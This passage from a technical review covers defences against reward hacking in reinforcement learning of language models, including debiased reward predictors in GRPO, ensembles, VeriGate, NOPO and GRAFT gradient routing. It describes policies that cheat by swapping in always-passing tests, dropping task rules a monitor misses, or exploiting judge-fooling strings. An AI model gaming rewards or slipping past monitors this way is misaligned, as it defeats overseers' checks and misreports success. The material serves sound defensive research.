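Subtracting the group mean adds no bias, because the average of $c_i-\operatorname{mean}(c)$ over the choice of labels is $r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)$, but dividing by the group's standard deviation does. Suppose all eight rollouts of a prompt are wrong, the predictor accepts one, and each rollout has a 10% chance of being labelled. In Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, the false positive gets an advantage of 0.875 if it has no label and −7.875 if it has one, which averages to zero. In standard GRPO it gets 2.65 or −2.65, because the division shrinks the large correction to the same size as the unlabelled advantage. The average is 2.12, so the labels remove only a fifth of the error. Clipping the ratio or capping the gradient can also reduce the rare large corrections.

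The labels must also come from a random draw. A developer who labels only suspicious rollouts loses the guarantee. Suspicious rollouts can be labelled more often than others if every rollout has some chance of selection and each difference between true and predicted reward is divided by that rollout's chance. The predictor must also score a batch before it learns from that batch's labels, or its errors on the labelled rollouts will be smaller than its errors on the rest. PRIME's process model already scores each batch before training on it.

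No published GRPO run seems to use this estimator. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) describes a similar method that draws on survey sampling and on doubly robust estimation, which also combines a model's predictions with observed outcomes. The label-saving methods that Gupta and Joshi review use true checks in other ways. One accepts a majority answer only if a formal proof in Lean supports it, and averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for true rewards. Another weights the votes using a tool with a precision of only 25 to 39%. This weighting beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but using the same tool to discard answers made training worse.

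Egashira and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this correction in its use of labels, applying the exact checker on every tenth step. Those steps rewarded correct answers at ordinary weight, while the other nine in every ten kept rewarding "python", and the policy collapsed. If the same number of labels were spread over all steps and each difference between the true and predicted rewards were multiplied by ten, the updates under Dr. GRPO would not, on average, push the policy towards the word. Whether a policy could learn despite the added variance is untested.

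## Limiting the damage during training

A developer who can't get true labels for every batch can still limit how much a flawed reward harms the policy. The oldest safeguards restrict how far training moves the policy, whatever the reward is.

### Limits on movement

Clipping limits how much a token's probability can change within one batch. With a 20% limit, an exploit that begins with a token of probability 0.001 can still become almost certain within about 38 batches, because $1.2^{38}$ is about 1,000. The same limit applies to a correct solution method that starts out equally rare.

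The KL penalty restricts the total distance from the reference model. Suppose that one kind of answer grows from 1% to 50% of the policy's output and the rest keeps its proportions. The KL divergence is then

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99}=1.6$$

whether the answers are correct or worthless. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that staying near the reference model is less useful if the predictor learned from some other model's text, and that a developer wants the policy to move away wherever the improvement is real.

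Early stopping limits the number of updates. Stopping when the true reward peaks keeps the gains made up to that point, but the predicted reward keeps rising past the peak, so it can't be used to locate it. A step count from an earlier run is a poor substitute, because the exploits that Wang, Hao and colleagues planted took over at steps ranging from 68 to 478. Some runs have no peak to stop at; for example, the policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained against a process model never exceeded 4% accuracy.

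### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An ensemble scores each rollout with several predictors, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores. One takes the mean and another takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_k)-\lambda\operatorname{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k)$$

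If one of five predictors gives an off-topic response 0.9 and the other four give it 0.1, the mean is 0.26, the lowest score is 0.1, and the penalised score with $\lambda=0.5$ is 0.21. If all five give it 0.9, every method returns 0.9.

Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, after flipping 25% of the labels. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of the true reward. With PPO, optimising the lowest score or the penalised score reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, which noticeably lowered final performance.

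Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable result with human preference labels. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but disagreed on the outputs of trained policies. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n selection for summaries, pretraining ensembles beat the untrained policy's output 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for fine-tuning ensembles and 85.3% for single models.

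Some exploits worked against every member of the ensemble. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the helpfulness data, but about half of the policy's responses after training against the ensemble. When the reward was summary quality, summaries doubled in length. The suggested explanation is that the policy moves far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble converges to the policy that is optimal for its members' average reward, including any bias they share.

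Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the standard formula for clustered samples gives

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}=2.18$$

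effective votes. More judges with the same correlation could never provide more than 1 / 0.391 = 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the questions. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

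Kohli chose many questions that people disagree on and didn't train a policy. Training would probably make the overlap in errors matter more, because a vote leaves only the shared errors, and the policy update reinforces them.

A developer who takes the lowest score from several preference-trained predictors first needs to remove each predictor's arbitrary offset. Otherwise, the predictor with the lowest offset would always supply the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that keeps the scores near zero. In GRPO, subtracting each predictor's group mean before combining the scores would also remove the offset.

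### Using the predictor only when every rollout fails

If a ground-truth check exists but often gives no signal, a developer can use the learned predictor only in the groups where the check gives none. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) starts from groups in which every rollout fails an answer check. Before GRPO, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters produced such groups on 45.6% of the prompts in the MATH training set, and it still did so on 39.9% after one epoch. In these groups, only the KL penalty acts on the policy, pulling it back towards the reference model.

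A process model can rank these failed rollouts. The simplest design multiplies its step scores and uses the product as the reward on every prompt. Agrawal and colleagues found that this ruined the small policy:

| Reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check, GRPO | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Answer check, Dr. GRPO | 71.8% | 44.4% | 15.7% |
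| Product of step scores on every prompt | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| Product of step scores, only if all rollouts fail | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| VeriGate's step advantages on every prompt | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

VeriGate applies a simple rule to each group:

- If some rollouts pass and others fail, GRPO uses the answer check alone.
- If all pass, the rewards cause no update.
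- If all fail, the process model supplies the advantages.

In the last case, each step receives the sum of its own score and those of all later steps:

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in rollout $i$, which has $S_i$ steps. VeriGate subtracts the mean of all these sums in the group from each sum, divides by their standard deviation, and assigns the resulting advantage to every token in the step. A step therefore gets credit for good steps that follow it, and a promising step followed by poor ones gets little.

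The sums also depend on position. If every rollout has three steps and every step scores 0.9, the sums are 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9, and the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The update then favours the first step and penalises the last, although both received the same score from the process model. Longer rollouts also start with larger sums. Still, VeriGate scored higher than a version without the summing, which reached 38.4% on MATH-500.

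The restriction to failed groups explains the recovery better than the property that Agrawal and colleagues present as protection against reward hacking. They prove that adding a constant to all the sums in a group, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged, but GRPO has the same property for whole-rollout scores, including the product that caused the collapse. With the restriction, even the product of step scores did about as well as the answer check on GSM8K and MATH-500. An exploit learned on unsolved prompts brings no extra reward in groups where the answer check separates the rollouts.

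VeriGate's gain over ordinary training is modest. It averaged 27.8% on the paper's six tests, compared with 24.8% for GRPO and 26.6% for Dr. GRPO, which uses no process model. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, using the product of step scores as the reward barely changed GSM8K accuracy, which was 92.0%, compared with 92.3% for the answer check. The reason isn't obvious, since that policy got every answer in a group wrong almost as often, on 41.7% of prompts.

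Scores from a second process model support the claim that VeriGate reduces exploitation. On hard prompts, rollouts from the collapsed policy averaged 0.51 on the process model used in training but 0.03 on the second. VeriGate's rollouts averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both policies solved fewer than 2% of these prompts, so the scores don't establish that VeriGate improves reasoning. The process model used in training separated correct from wrong solutions less well on harder datasets, so VeriGate uses it where it is least reliable. Unlike VeriGate, the combined reward that Shum and colleagues used for coding agents also ranks rollouts in mixed and all-passing groups.

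### Rechecking only the rejections

TinyV, the small verifier that rechecks a rule's rejections, addresses the opposite weakness of an answer check, which is rejecting correct answers. It reads each rejected answer together with the question and the reference answer. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it on 159,000 answers, half correct and half wrong, labelled by larger language models.

Rechecking recovers groups that would otherwise give no signal. Early in training, the rule marked every rollout wrong on 50% of the prompts, while larger language models did so on only 35%. Most of the improvement in average accuracy came from one benchmark of hard-to-check answers, where Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. Scores on the other three benchmarks changed by −1.2 to +1.0 points. Language models graded the first benchmark, so its grading may share some of TinyV's leniency. The rule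 was also known to fail on the training questions, so the benefit on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

TinyV is open to the same kind of exploit as Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier. A rollout that TinyV mistakenly approves earns the full reward in every kind of group, whereas VeriGate never gives a failed rollout the reward of a correct one.

### Learning only from rejections

Some checks are reliable in only one direction. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes may still contain a bug. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this with public programming tests. The tests rejected 82% to 91% of the wrong programs and none of the correct ones, but 20% to 67% of the programs they accepted were wrong.

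Their method, NOPO, makes rejected rollouts less likely and never directly reinforces accepted ones. The loss for a rejected rollout is

$$L=\frac{2}{b}\log\left(1+e^{b\Delta}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the log of the rollout's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and $b$ is 0.1. The push against the rollout fades as it becomes rarer. It halves after the probability has fallen by a factor of about 59,000, which is only about 1% per token in a rollout of 1,000 tokens.

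NOPO also multiplies the loss by the share of rollouts in the group that the check accepted. If the check accepts three of eight, each rejected rollout gets a weight of 3/8. A group with no accepted rollouts causes no update. At the start of training, these weights match the negative advantages in Dr. GRPO in size, so NOPO begins as Dr. GRPO without the positive advantages.

Dropping the positive half still lets false positives gain probability because, as with the forward correction, the probability that rejected rollouts lose goes to the others. Averaged over many samples of one prompt, the first update therefore has the same direction as rewarding every accepted rollout. Any protection must come from the fading push, the lower weight on hard prompts or the randomness of small samples.

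The measured effect was favourable on CodeContests, a set of programming problems. Before training, 20.7% of the programs accepted from Qwen3-4B were wrong. NOPO reduced that share to 16.6%, while GRPO increased it. The benefit depends on how many attempts the user allows:

| Problems solved on CodeContests | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
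| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO therefore suits a developer who can sample many programs and has a way to pick the right one. GRPO was much better for a single answer, despite its false positives. In this table, training and testing used the same problems, although training relied only on the public tests. After training on CodeContests, NOPO solved 29.5% of the problems in three other code benchmarks within 16 attempts, compared with 23.3% for GRPO.

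The method needs a check that catches many failures. When the policy's own base model checked maths solutions for errors, it flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones, and the method scored 0.9 points above GRPO with one model and 0.5 points below it with the other. Long training could also make the outputs increasingly random, so the researchers kept the last checkpoint before this became visible.

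Many learned predictors don't qualify. AceMath-7B-RM, the maths reward model described earlier, rejects 39% of correct solutions and 98% of wrong ones. If half of all solutions were correct, 28% of those it rejected would be correct, and NOPO would suppress them.

### Confining exploits to removable parameters

When a monitor can detect some exploits, the usual response is to subtract a penalty from the reward of flagged rollouts, but this makes exploits that the monitor misses relatively more rewarding. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead leave the reward unchanged and use the monitor to decide which parameters each rollout updates (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*).

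Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two adapters, which are small sets of extra neurons in every layer. One is for behaviour to keep and the other for behaviour to remove. Training works as follows:

1. The policy writes rollouts with both adapters switched on, and the ordinary reward scores them.
2. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters.
3. Flagged rollouts update only the removable adapter, with doubled gradients.
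4. The program also trains the adapter to keep on its own, in a separate environment without exploits.
5. After training, the developer deletes the removable adapter.

GRAFT leaves flagged rollouts out of the group mean. Suppose three of eight rollouts are flagged exploits with a reward of 1, one is an honest success and four are honest failures. The mean of the five unflagged rewards is 0.2 and the standard deviation of all eight is 0.5, so the success gets an advantage of 1.6 and each failure gets −0.4. With the exploits in the mean, the advantages would be 1 and −1, so the honest rollouts would on balance push the kept adapter away from its own output.

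In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into a target value and return the test that checked the result. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or changing the problem. The monitor detected only the replaced test. With a penalty, the policy stopped replacing the test but removed the rule in about 26% of rollouts, which the monitor did not detect.

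With GRAFT, the policy replaced the test in up to 38% of rollouts during training. After the researchers deleted the removable adapter, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the policy solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. With the same two adapters but no routing, cheating remained at about 22%. Ward and colleagues suggest that the detected exploit already earned the full reward, so the undetected ones could not increase it.

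GRAFT can fail if the policy comes to produce only exploits, because it then has no honest successes to learn from. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters, so deleting the removable one can also remove useful skills. Undetected exploits survive the deletion if what the removable adapter learned doesn't extend to them. In six toy environments with a 135-million-parameter model, GRAFT reduced cheating more than the alternatives did, but a penalty often gave better task performance.

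The experiments also favoured the method, because the researchers chose settings where penalties fail and used simple rule-based monitors. They didn't test a language model as the monitor, and their only experiment with long agent sessions used supervised training. None of the tests used a learned reward predictor, so a developer who has one would still need a separate monitor that detects some of the predictor's false positives.

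### Monitoring with true labels

The penalty experiment shows why a developer should check the policy's current rollouts against the true reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the true reward alongside the training reward. They also recommend reporting the predictor's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They advise against treating the randomness of the outputs as a sign that training is going well.

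The number of labels needed is moderate. Suppose that the false-positive rate starts at 2% and the developer wants to detect a rise to 10%, with an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Comparing two samples of equal size takes about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.02\times 0.98+0.10\times 0.90)}{(0.10-0.02)^2}=134$$

wrong rollouts at each checkpoint, or 140 with a small margin. If a large sample before training has already fixed the initial rate at 2%, 55 wrong rollouts are enough. An alarm at four or more acceptances then detects the rise 81% of the time and goes off by mistake 2.4% of the time.

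The developer doesn't know which rollouts are wrong before labelling them, so the total grows with the policy's success rate:

| Success rate | Labels per checkpoint, comparing two samples | Labels per checkpoint, initial rate known |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 156 | 61 |
| 50% | 280 | 110 |
| 90% | 1,400 | 550 |

Each label should come from a different prompt. Xin measured a within-group error correlation of 0.53 for rule-based checkers. At that correlation, 280 rollouts, eight from each of 35 prompts, would carry about as much information as 59 independent ones. Labelling only accepted rollouts can roughly halve the number of labels needed. With a 50% success rate and a 20% false-negative rate, it takes about 130 labels per checkpoint to detect a rise from 2.4% to 11.1% in the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong. However, these labels can't be used to measure false negatives, and the share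 of accepted rollouts that are wrong also changes when the success rate does.

If each check has a 2.4% risk of a false alarm, 20 checks have a 39% chance of producing at least one, so the developer should confirm an alarm on a second sample before stopping the run. A later repair to the predictor may not last. Li, Wu and Liu, whose study Gupta and Joshi review, fine-tuned a judge on strings that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses they had seen, but a new search found strings that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

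A model that supplies the trusted score should be trained differently from the predictor. Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. They found more reward hacking when they used a separate language model that had not been trained on those data. An independent model can still share a weakness with the predictor, as GPT-4.1 did in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so some of the labels should come from tests, exact answers or people.

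Collapse can depend on the random seed, so developers should test any of these safeguards with several seeds and on more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and only seven tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning.
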